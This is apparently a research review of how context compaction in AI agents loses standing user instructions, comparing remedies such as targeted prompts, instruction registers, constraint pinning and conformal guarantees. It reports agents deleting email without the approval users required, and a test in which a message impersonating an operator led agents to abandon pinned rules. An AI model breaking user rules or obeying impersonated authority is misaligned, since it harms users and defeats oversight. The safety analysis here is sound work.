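*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) defines distortion by the agent's behaviour. After a compaction, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to its next actions given the summary with those it would assign given the full history. The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, summed over every token of the agent's actions until the next compaction. A larger distortion lowers the summary's reward, and training also moves the agent's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history.

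Suppose an agent with the full history would delete an email with probability 0.001, because it has instructions to ask first, and an agent with only the summary would do so with probability 0.37. The divergence at that step is

0.37 log₂(0.37/0.001) + 0.63 log₂(0.63/0.999) ≈ 2.7 bits

The summary has this distortion even if the task reward does not depend on the deletion and nobody has listed the instruction as important. If the agent never comes close to deleting anything before the next compaction, losing the instruction may cause almost no distortion.

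With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token window, this method was more accurate than training on task reward alone, scoring 62.8% instead of 58.2% on a search benchmark and 51.1% instead of 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Both parts were needed for the full gain, and adding only the reward for summaries lowered the search score to 56.7%. Jiang and colleagues always kept the task instruction outside the summary, so these results don't show whether the method protects rules stated in that instruction.

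The method also preserves only behaviour that the model can show with its full history. Some models, such as Qwen3-30B in Wang and colleagues' tests, barely follow early instructions even without compaction. For such a model, a summary could drop an early instruction with almost no distortion by this measure, even though the user would still want the agent to follow it.

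## Asking for, listing and re-inserting what must survive

A developer can protect standing instructions without training a new summariser. They can ask for the instructions in the summarising prompt, use a separate program to keep a list of them, or have the software around the model copy known rules unchanged instead of passing them through the summariser. Each method makes part of the distortion measure explicit.

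### Asking in the prompt

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's general summarising prompt with a request to preserve every user constraint that should govern later responses and to state each one explicitly with its details. They tested this on the WildChat histories, where retention had been lowest.

| Summariser and prompt | Instructions kept | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
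| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 1.3% | 54.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, targeted prompt | 24.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 3.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, targeted prompt | 37.6% | 71.2% |

The targeted prompt helped a great deal, but the summaries still omitted more than 60% of the instructions. Those that survived seem to have worked about as well as fresh reminders. Restating an instruction after the summary raises compliance on WildChat by about 40 percentage points. If each additional instruction that Qwen3 kept had that full effect, compliance would have risen by 0.343 × 40 ≈ 14 points; it rose by 15. The prompt's main weakness is therefore that the summaries still omit most instructions.

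The Pi prompt has a heading for constraints, but the heading doesn't guarantee that the summary will keep them, because the prompt also lets the summariser write "(none)" under it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let developers specify

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer can request a summary at any point or set a token threshold that triggers one. The developer can also keep the latest turns word for word and write the summarising prompt. Anthropic's older documentation warns that a custom prompt completely replaces the default, so a developer who writes only "keep the user's rules" loses the default's request for the current state and next steps. To reproduce the targeted prompt that Wang and colleagues tested, the developer would have to copy the default text and add to it.

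Published examples of custom prompts tend to leave rules out. The one in Anthropic's older documentation focuses on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, gives one for a customer service agent that covers completed tickets, progress and next steps. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for its coding agent, Codex, includes an experimental setting that loads a custom prompt from a file. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, describes custom prompts as an option for Codex's local summariser, and his example lists the task, changed files, decisions, blockers and next steps. These are just illustrations, but a developer who copies one will be asking only for the information needed to continue the task.

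Navid also gives a prompt for chat programs that does ask for the user's constraints and preferences. In his demonstration, the user asks three questions about Python and states no preferences, but the summary describes a style with Markdown headers and short code blocks under the heading for context to preserve. Elsewhere it lists a rule to "always" include a certain line of code in examples. Both come from the model's own earlier answers, and a model that continues from the summary could wrongly treat them as the user's wishes. A retention score would miss this error because it counts only omissions.

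OpenAI's API gives developers less control over content. They can choose when compaction happens, but the current guide lists no setting for what the result must keep. The result is an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable", so nobody outside the company can read it to check for missing rules.

Automatic compaction preserves some settings exactly. OpenAI's service carries over the declarations of tools that a developer added during the conversation, and re-issues the latest values for reasoning effort and output format. A reply format that a developer specifies through that setting therefore survives compaction, but an instruction that a user types, such as "use only bullet points", may not.

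The user's messages may also survive. A sample response in OpenAI's reference pages contains the user's message unchanged beside the encrypted item. According to earlier documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, all previous user messages stayed word for word. In its current guide, OpenAI states only that the new context can include some earlier items. Keeping every user message would protect any rule the user typed, but not one the agent read in a file.

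### A register of instructions

Wang and colleagues' remedy uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of the summariser to keep track of standing instructions. After each user message, the model checks whether the message contains one. It also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list of instructions already recorded, so that it can avoid duplicates. It records an instruction only if it would clearly still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. For each instruction, it writes one sentence and quotes the words that support it.

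The program stores this register outside the conversation and adds it after the summary at every compaction. Averaged over the compressors that Wang and colleagues tested, the results were:

| Source | Kept by the summary | Recorded in the register | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, with register | Compliance, instruction restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
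| OpenResearcher | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| WildChat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The register takes little time to run because the small model skips tool results and the assistant's long replies. Processing a 100,000-token history took 0.03 seconds for OpenResearcher, which has a single user message, and at most 12.93 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per message, for WildChat, which averages 257 user messages.

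The standard version of the test was fairly easy in one respect, because each planted instruction began with "For the rest of this session". That phrase nearly settles whether the instruction should last, which is what the small model has to decide. An instruction like "Don't act until I tell you to" contains no such phrase. Wang and colleagues report the register's results only for planted instructions, not for the 126 they collected from real software issues.

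The register was least reliable for instructions about what the agent may do, such as waiting for approval before sending a message. It recorded 88.2% of these on average and 82.7% on WildChat, compared with 97.1% of preferences such as metric units. Omissions were therefore most common where they are likely to do the most harm. The retention score also doesn't penalize sentences the small model recorded by mistake, so a register with many invented rules could still score well.

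### Pinning known rules

When a developer already has the text of a rule, the summariser doesn't need to handle it. *Governance Decay* describes *constraint pinning*, in which the surrounding program holds the rules in a protected store, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. In Chen's tests, this reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models. A larger experiment with five of the models also found no violations, which puts the true rate below about 1.4% at 95% confidence. Each scenario had only one, clearly stated policy, so these results don't show how well a program would find rules scattered through a real conversation.

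Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these requests with pinning and 90% when the rule was in the uncompressed context.

Putting a rule in the system prompt works equally well if the program always preserves that prompt. Chen delivered the same company rules in different ways and measured how much compaction raised the violation rate. The increase was 50 percentage points for a user's standing instruction, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory, 33 for a tool result and zero for the system prompt. But users often can't edit the system prompt, and many rules arrive after the session begins.

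Some products already do something similar. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads standing preferences from files named CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation. OpenClaw can re-insert chosen sections of its instruction file after compaction, but this is off by default. With Anthropic's threshold method, a developer can pause the service after it writes a summary and add messages before the agent continues.

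Chen's tests also showed that pinning can fail. When a recent message was written as if the operator were withdrawing the pinned rules, violations rose from zero to 17%. Labelling the rules as fixed by the operator lowered the rate only to 10%. If authority consists of words in the context, a model can't reliably tell a real operator from an impostor, so Chen concludes that genuine changes need a trusted channel outside the text.

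### The price of a guarantee

Suppose d is the summariser's ordinary distortion measure. Requiring a list of items replaces it with

d′(x, x̂) = ∞ if x̂ omits a listed item, and d(x, x̂) otherwise

The best compressor under d′ never omits a listed item that was in the source, however little weight d gave it. When the total length is fixed, the space has to come from something else. Suppose a summary can hold 100 tokens and the summariser can choose from these items:

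| Item | Tokens | Value under d |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the next steps | 60 | 9 |
| List of changed files | 40 | 5 |
| An error already fixed | 25 | 2 |
| The user's rule | 30 | 1 |

Without a list of required items, the best summary contains the plan and the changed files, worth 14 together. Requiring the rule leaves 70 tokens, which are best used for the plan, so the changed files are left out and the total value under d falls to 10. Giving the rule any value above 5 would have produced the same summary. By listing the rule, the developer doesn't need to estimate its value, but gives up the chance to find that the files mattered more. The loss may be small here, because an agent can usually look up which files it has changed.

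A register or pinned rule normally sits outside the summary, so it takes space from the agent's later work rather than from the summary. Chen's pinned rules averaged about 47 tokens, so twenty of them would take about 940. That is more than the average summary in Wang and colleagues' tests but less than 1% of a 100,000-token context, so space is rarely a good reason to leave out a known rule. An agent may struggle to follow a long list, however. Chen added 15 irrelevant rules to the relevant one and still saw no violations, but nobody appears to have tested lists of several hundred.

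A compulsory list also gives no way to choose between its own items. If two listed rules take 60 tokens each and only 100 are available, every summary has infinite distortion, so d′ cannot rank the summaries. A developer would then need finite penalties instead.

### What a list leaves out

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the small model compares each new instruction with those already in the register to avoid repetition, but it has no step for changing or deleting an entry. If a user first says "run commands without asking me" and later says "show me each command and wait", both go into the register, and the agent has to work out that the second replaced the first. The 15 test instructions include a pair much like this, but each history contained only one instruction, so the tests never produced a conflict.

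Even a perfect copy of an instruction may not show whether it still applies. Suppose a user says "Don't act until I tell you to" and later approves a batch of deletions. The small model ignores requests about the current task, so it would not record the approval, and after compaction the register would still contain the instruction to wait. The agent would have to learn of the approval from the summary, and it could delete the wrong things if the summary misstated what the approval covered.

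OpenClaw handles changes in the summary itself, by instructing the summariser to update the main decisions when a user corrects them and to keep replaced facts only as labelled history or exact quotations. This relies on the summariser detecting the correction, which the register was meant to make unnecessary. A program could instead let users delete rules from a settings page that the agent can't edit. That would also meet Chen's requirement for a trusted channel, but users would have to manage their instructions outside the conversation.

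Preferences that a user never states are harder still. Someone who shortens three of an agent's drafts probably wants shorter drafts, but Wang and colleagues tell their small model to ignore one-off corrections. They also exclude background facts that don't imply a rule, so a mention of a nut allergy might be excluded, although it should affect every later restaurant booking. Chen pins only rules that a program can quote, which excludes implied ones. A less strict extractor would catch more of these preferences but also produce more false ones.

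Lists work best for things that someone can name in advance. A hospital could require every summary to include allergies and current medication, but it could not list an unusual remark in a patient's record that later explains new symptoms. Whether the reader learns of such details still depends on the model's implicit distortion measure, unless the reader can return to the original and has some reason to look.

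### Recognised, present and obeyed

An instruction can fail to affect an agent because the program never recognised it, because the compressed context doesn't contain it, or because the agent disregards it. A single compliance score can't distinguish these causes. Recognition is the hardest to test in ordinary use, because the test requires a full list of the instructions in the original history. Researchers get this list by planting the instructions or by reading the history themselves.

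If a program copies a rule word for word, it can confirm that the rule is present by comparing text. Checking a paraphrase requires judging its meaning, and both papers used language models for this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly always agreed with each other and with a human. Most summaries lacked the instruction, so two judges who usually answered "no" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.93 for the two models, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

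Chen's judges were less consistent. The main judge agreed with a simple keyword check on 83% of the cases that both scored. Three judges from different model families then scored 81 compacted contexts, and pairs of them agreed on between 62% and 83%. One of the three labelled every rule "dropped". It still matched the majority verdict 78% of the time, because that verdict was "dropped" for 63 of the 81, but its kappa was zero, meaning no agreement beyond chance. It also biased the vote, because a rule could count as kept only if both of the other judges labelled it kept.

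The difference may come from the question each study asked. Wang and colleagues asked whether one known sentence was still present as an instruction. Chen asked whether a short summary still preserved a policy, and judges can reasonably disagree when the policy has lost a detail. Chen's main result doesn't depend on the judges, since a program graded the violations. The link between lost rules and violations also held under the majority vote, with violations in none of the 18 contexts that kept the rule and in 40% of the 63 that dropped it.

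Obedience needs a separate test, because an agent can break a rule that is still in its context. The inbox agent sometimes did this even after the user restated the instruction. A tool that required the user to confirm each deletion would have blocked every unapproved one, whatever the summary contained. Software can also enforce a spending limit or a ban on outside email addresses, but it can't easily check whether an agent has consulted the best source or respected a preference that the user only hinted at.

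## Mathematical guarantees about what is preserved

Copying a rule word for word guarantees that it survives compression, but a person or program must first identify the rule. Two lines of research offer guarantees without requiring a list of what to keep. In one, the user specifies which changes to a text could never affect a later task. In the other, people mark the important sentences in sample documents, and a statistical procedure limits how often a summary loses too many important sentences.

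### Changes that no later task depends on

The information bottleneck needs a variable Y for the compressed version to predict, but nobody can list everything an agent may have to do later. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) instead describes what the later tasks have in common. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone crops or brightens it, so many tasks can ignore such changes.

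Write x ~ x′ when two inputs differ only by harmless changes. A task Y is *invariant* if p(Y | x) = p(Y | x′) for every such pair. The harmless changes sort all possible inputs into groups, and a *maximal invariant* M gives each group its own label:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if x ~ x′

A compressed version that keeps M(x) is as useful as the original for every invariant task. It can't keep any less, because naming the group is itself an invariant task. Dubois and colleagues define distortion as the largest increase in log loss, across all invariant tasks, from predicting with the compressed version instead of the original. The increase is largest for the task of predicting M, so the lowest possible rate is

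Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

where δ is the permitted increase in bits, up to H[M(X)]. This is the earlier formula for log loss with M(X) in place of the whole source. For example, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses holds 1,000 bits. If no later task depends on the order of the tosses, the number of heads is a maximal invariant, and its entropy is only about 6 bits.

In text, the wording of an instruction might be allowed to change as long as who may do what stays the same. "Ana may send the draft once the agent has checked it" and "After the agent's check, Ana can send the draft" would then belong to the same group. "The agent may send the draft once Ana has checked it" would belong to a different group, although it uses the same words as the first sentence.

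Suppose a message states separately whether an agent may delete, archive or forward email without asking. The eight combinations of permissions are equally likely, and each has 64 equally likely wordings. The message holds 3 + 6 = 9 bits, but the maximal invariant holds only the 3 bits for the permissions. At δ = 0, the code preserves all three permissions in every message that can occur. At δ = 1, it could omit whether the agent may delete email from every message, since that loses exactly one bit. Log loss weights the three permissions equally, so only δ = 0 guarantees that the most important one is preserved.

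### Image compressors and incomplete lists

Nobody has a formula for M for photographs, so Dubois and colleagues trained neural networks on examples of harmless changes. In one method, they trained the network to recognise which compressed images came from the same original. On STL10, a set of small photographs, this method compressed images 121 times as much as the lossless PNG format with no loss of classification accuracy. JPEG compressed them 3 times as much as PNG and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points.

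They also adapted CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, which in effect treats an image and its caption as equivalent. The resulting compressor needed about 1,350 bits for a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, compared with about 1.5 million for JPEG. A classifier using the compressed versions was 76.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a strong model of the time using the originals.

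The theorem describes the best possible code, and a trained network may fall short of it. When the only task was to identify a handwritten digit, the optimum was 3.3 bits, and the two trained compressors used 5.7 and 5.9 bits. Keeping the information also doesn't ensure that a model can use it. On images of biological tissue, compressing CLIP's output lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%, even though the necessary information seemed to still be there when the researchers checked whether images with different labels had the same code.

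The guarantee also depends on a correct list of harmless changes. If an image compressor keeps only what a caption would convey, it may be impossible to trace each object's outline later. Dubois and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the original in case the tasks change.

Harmless changes are harder to define for text. Treating "may cause" and "causes" as equivalent lets the compressor discard a finding's uncertainty. Order may be irrelevant for coin tosses, but it determines which of two conflicting instructions applies.

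Small changes can also add up. The theory requires that if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″, then x ~ x″. A user might accept each step in changing "must ask first" to "should ask first", then to "should usually ask first", then to "could ask first". The theory would then treat the first and last versions as equivalent, and the code could discard the difference between an obligation and an option.

### Learning the distortion measure late

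A compressor may have to serve users with different priorities. *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion* (Mahmood and Wagner, 2021) studies a system whose designers must fix the codebook, the shared list of possible reconstructions, before they know the distortion measure. The encoder receives the measure along with the data, but the decoder never receives it.

If there are m possible measures, the designers can combine m codebooks, and the encoder can begin each message with the number of the one it is using. With 16 measures this takes 4 bits, which is negligible for a long text. This method fails when the number of measures is infinite, but for a sequence of n symbols from a fixed alphabet, many measures accept and reject exactly the same reconstructions. Mahmood and Wagner showed that the number of measures that differ in which reconstructions they accept grows only as a power of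 n. Identifying one therefore takes a number of bits proportional to log n, so the extra bits per symbol approach zero as n grows.

The proofs assume that the symbols are independent and that distortion adds up symbol by symbol, neither of which is true of a conversation. The result still suggests that one summariser could serve many users without making the summaries much longer, if it is given each user's priorities when it writes.

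Learning which errors matter most is much less useful after compression than before it. *Source Coding With Encoder Side Information*, by Martinian, Wornell and Zamir, reports that information about the distortion measure can, under certain conditions, be as valuable at the encoder alone as at both the encoder and the decoder, and useless at the decoder alone. *Source Coding With Distortion Side Information At The Encoder* proves that such information is useless at the decoder alone when it is independent of the source and only scales the penalties for errors.

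Two coin tosses illustrate both results. Suppose only one toss matters and the code can send one bit. An encoder that knows which toss matters sends the result of that toss, and the reader writes it down for both tosses. The reader always gets the important toss right, even without knowing which it is. An encoder that doesn't know which toss matters might send the first, leaving the reader to guess the second. If the two tosses are equally likely to matter, the reader gets the important one wrong 25% of the time. Telling the reader afterwards which toss mattered doesn't improve the guess.

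An agent that compacts its history before seeing the next request is in a similar position to the second encoder. So was the assistant that had to evict its cache before it saw the question about an allergy. A compressor that can't know the question must either keep everything that any likely question could need or risk failure.

### Setting a threshold with labelled documents

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to set that risk in advance. Its summaries are extractive, meaning they consist of whole sentences copied from the document. A language model scores each sentence for importance, and the summary keeps every sentence whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a procedure fails.

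The user chooses β, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and α, the permitted failure rate. People then mark the important sentences in a set of calibration documents. For each document, the procedure finds the highest score threshold that keeps the required share. If β is 80% and a document's five important sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the summary must keep four of them, so the threshold is 0.6. If β is 100%, the summary must keep all five, so the threshold is 0.3.

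With n calibration documents, the procedure sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, where α is the permitted failure rate. For 99 documents and a permitted failure rate of 10%, this is the 10th smallest value.

This is because a new document of the same kind is equally likely to take any place when all 100 documents are ranked by their highest workable threshold. The summary fails only if the new document's threshold is lower than the 10th smallest of the other 99. That would put it in one of the bottom ten places, which has a 10% chance.

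This reasoning holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores make the summary longer, because the threshold has to fall until enough important sentences are kept. The number of labelled documents limits how small the failure rate α can be. With 99 documents, α can be no lower than 1%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999. The 90% success rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration documents. For a particular set of 99, the true rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

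### Coverage and length

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on five collections, using one of them in two versions and 100 calibration documents each time. Requiring 80% of the important sentences to survive in 80% of documents, with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave these results:

| Documents | Average number of sentences | Share marked important | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 46 | 10% | 37% |
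| Customer-service chats in Chinese | 26 | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | 31 | 10% | 26% |
| Scientific papers, main parts only | 41 | 6% | 41% |
| Scientific papers, full text | 216 | about 1% | 47% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 6 | 81% | 14% |

Only the first two collections had labels for individual sentences. For the others, the researchers derived labels by comparing each document with an existing summary, using a similarity score or GPT-4o mini.

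The procedure met its target for the share of successful summaries. On the earnings calls, the average share over 400 random choices of calibration documents was within about a percentage point of the target. An average call had 46 sentences, fewer than five of them important, but the summary kept about 29 so that it was reasonably likely to include most of the important ones. An agent's history usually has to shrink far more than that.

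Prompting a model for the same result was less reliable. When GPT-4o mini was given ten labelled examples and asked to keep a given share of the important information in each earnings call, only 55–70% of its summaries did so, against a target of 80%. Extracting sentences first and then asking the model to rewrite them more concisely worked much better at about the same length. However, the rewriting step has no guarantee, and it lowered coverage.

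### Expressing a preference through labels

A doctor and a hospital administrator could label the same records differently and get different thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. If a language model gives low scores to the details the administrator needs, the threshold has to fall until the summary includes nearly everything.

*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, also uses the labels to compute the scores. It puts labelled examples in the prompt, chooses them in four ways, and averages the four scores for each sentence. Averaging helps when each version gives a low score to a different important sentence. If one version gives two important sentences 0.2 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.3, the averages are 0.55 and 0.6. The lowest score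 for an important sentence rises to 0.55, so the threshold can be higher and the summary shorter.

Huang and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, including finding clauses in non-disclosure agreements. The share of successful outputs stayed within one percentage point of the target, and the outputs were up to about half as long as those from prompts that described what was relevant. The method needed 150 to 440 labelled documents per task.

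Examples alone did not always convey the whole preference. The standard prompt also contained a one-line description of the task. Removing it made little difference on six tasks, but lowered a measure of ranking accuracy from 0.88 to 0.55 on the task of finding personal information in medical notes.

### What an average allows

A guarantee of keeping most of the important sentences may not protect the one that matters most. Suppose every conversation has five important sentences, including "ask before deleting", which the scoring model always ranks last of the five. A summary that keeps the other four has kept 80% of the important sentences. Every summary could omit the rule about deleting, and the guarantee for β = 80% would still hold.

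Setting β to 100% fixes this problem but still allows complete failures in 10% of documents, and these failures may all be of one kind. If 8% of conversations contained a rule about deletion, the summaries could lose that rule every time and stay within the permitted failure rate. A user could mark only rules as important, but the guarantee would still allow the same failure for whichever kind of rule the scores missed.

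*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a procedure can meet its target rate overall but miss it for particular kinds of input. After calibration on questions about inventions and landmarks together, a standard procedure met its target for the combined set, but only a version that adapted to the input came close to the target within each category.

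Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, looked for the smallest cache that would keep failures to at most 5% of requests, with 95% confidence. They counted a failure whenever eviction lowered a model's score on a request by more than 10 points out of 100. Because an observed failure rate just under 5% could be luck, their procedure allowed at most 47 failures in 1,200 calibration requests, rather than the 60 that would equal 5%. If no eviction setting passed, the procedure kept the full cache.

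On a benchmark of 13 tasks, one method met the 5% limit on failures while keeping 35% of the cache, and then failed on 3.5% of new requests. But it failed 29% of the time when asked to find the most common words in a text, and that task accounted for 29 of the 46 failures. The 5% limit would give almost no protection to someone who used the model only for such questions.

Even the overall limit is guaranteed only if new documents resemble the calibration documents. A threshold set on short chats may fail on long coding sessions, and a user whose priorities change needs new labels.

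### Rewritten summaries and agent histories

Rewriting complicates the guarantee because a summary can express a sentence's content in other words. *CARE* doesn't change the summary, but shows clinicians the source sentences that are probably both important and missing from it. It uses one threshold for importance and another for whether the summary covers the sentence. Setting the importance threshold and then adding the coverage threshold without recalibrating left 19–50% of omissions unflagged, against a target of 15%. The calibration therefore has to include every step that can hide a sentence. For the same reason, a guarantee for extracted sentences doesn't extend to a later rewrite.

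With both thresholds calibrated together, between 2% and 10% of omissions per document went unflagged on average. But clinicians would have to check from 26% of the source sentences in short radiology reports to 72% in scientific articles. In the collections of long documents, 56–94% of documents still had at least one unflagged omission.

The flags may still help. In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the share of omissions that either a clinician or the program identified rose from 50% to 79%, with no increase in review time. The guarantee is relative to GPT-5's labels, so it may not hold for a clinician who considers different omissions important.

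*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents should keep, summarise or delete records of failed attempts. In one course-planning task, the researchers replaced a record of six failed checks with the same summary at different steps. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five runs with the full record and in none with the summary. At step 27, it succeeded in all five runs either way, and the summary saved 1,908 tokens. A fixed importance score for the record would therefore have been wrong at one of the two steps.

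They then trained a program to decide when to edit such records and tested it on separate tasks. The test limited two risks to 20% of tasks each: that an edit would lower the success rate, and that the edits would save nothing overall. With one model, none of the 30 calibration tasks showed harm, which put the true rate of harm below about 12%. On new tasks, the program edited the record at 16 of 37 points without changing the success rate, but it reduced the tokens processed by only 2.1%.

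Like ordinary benchmark scores, the test measures whether the agent finishes its task, not whether it breaks a rule. It also covers only one edit per run, whereas a working agent may compact its history many times. If each of ten compactions had an independent 10% chance of losing a rule, the rule would be gone by the end of about 65% of sessions. After the first compaction, the input contains an earlier summary, so it no longer resembles the original histories used for calibration. No published method appears to guarantee that a user's rules will survive repeated compaction.
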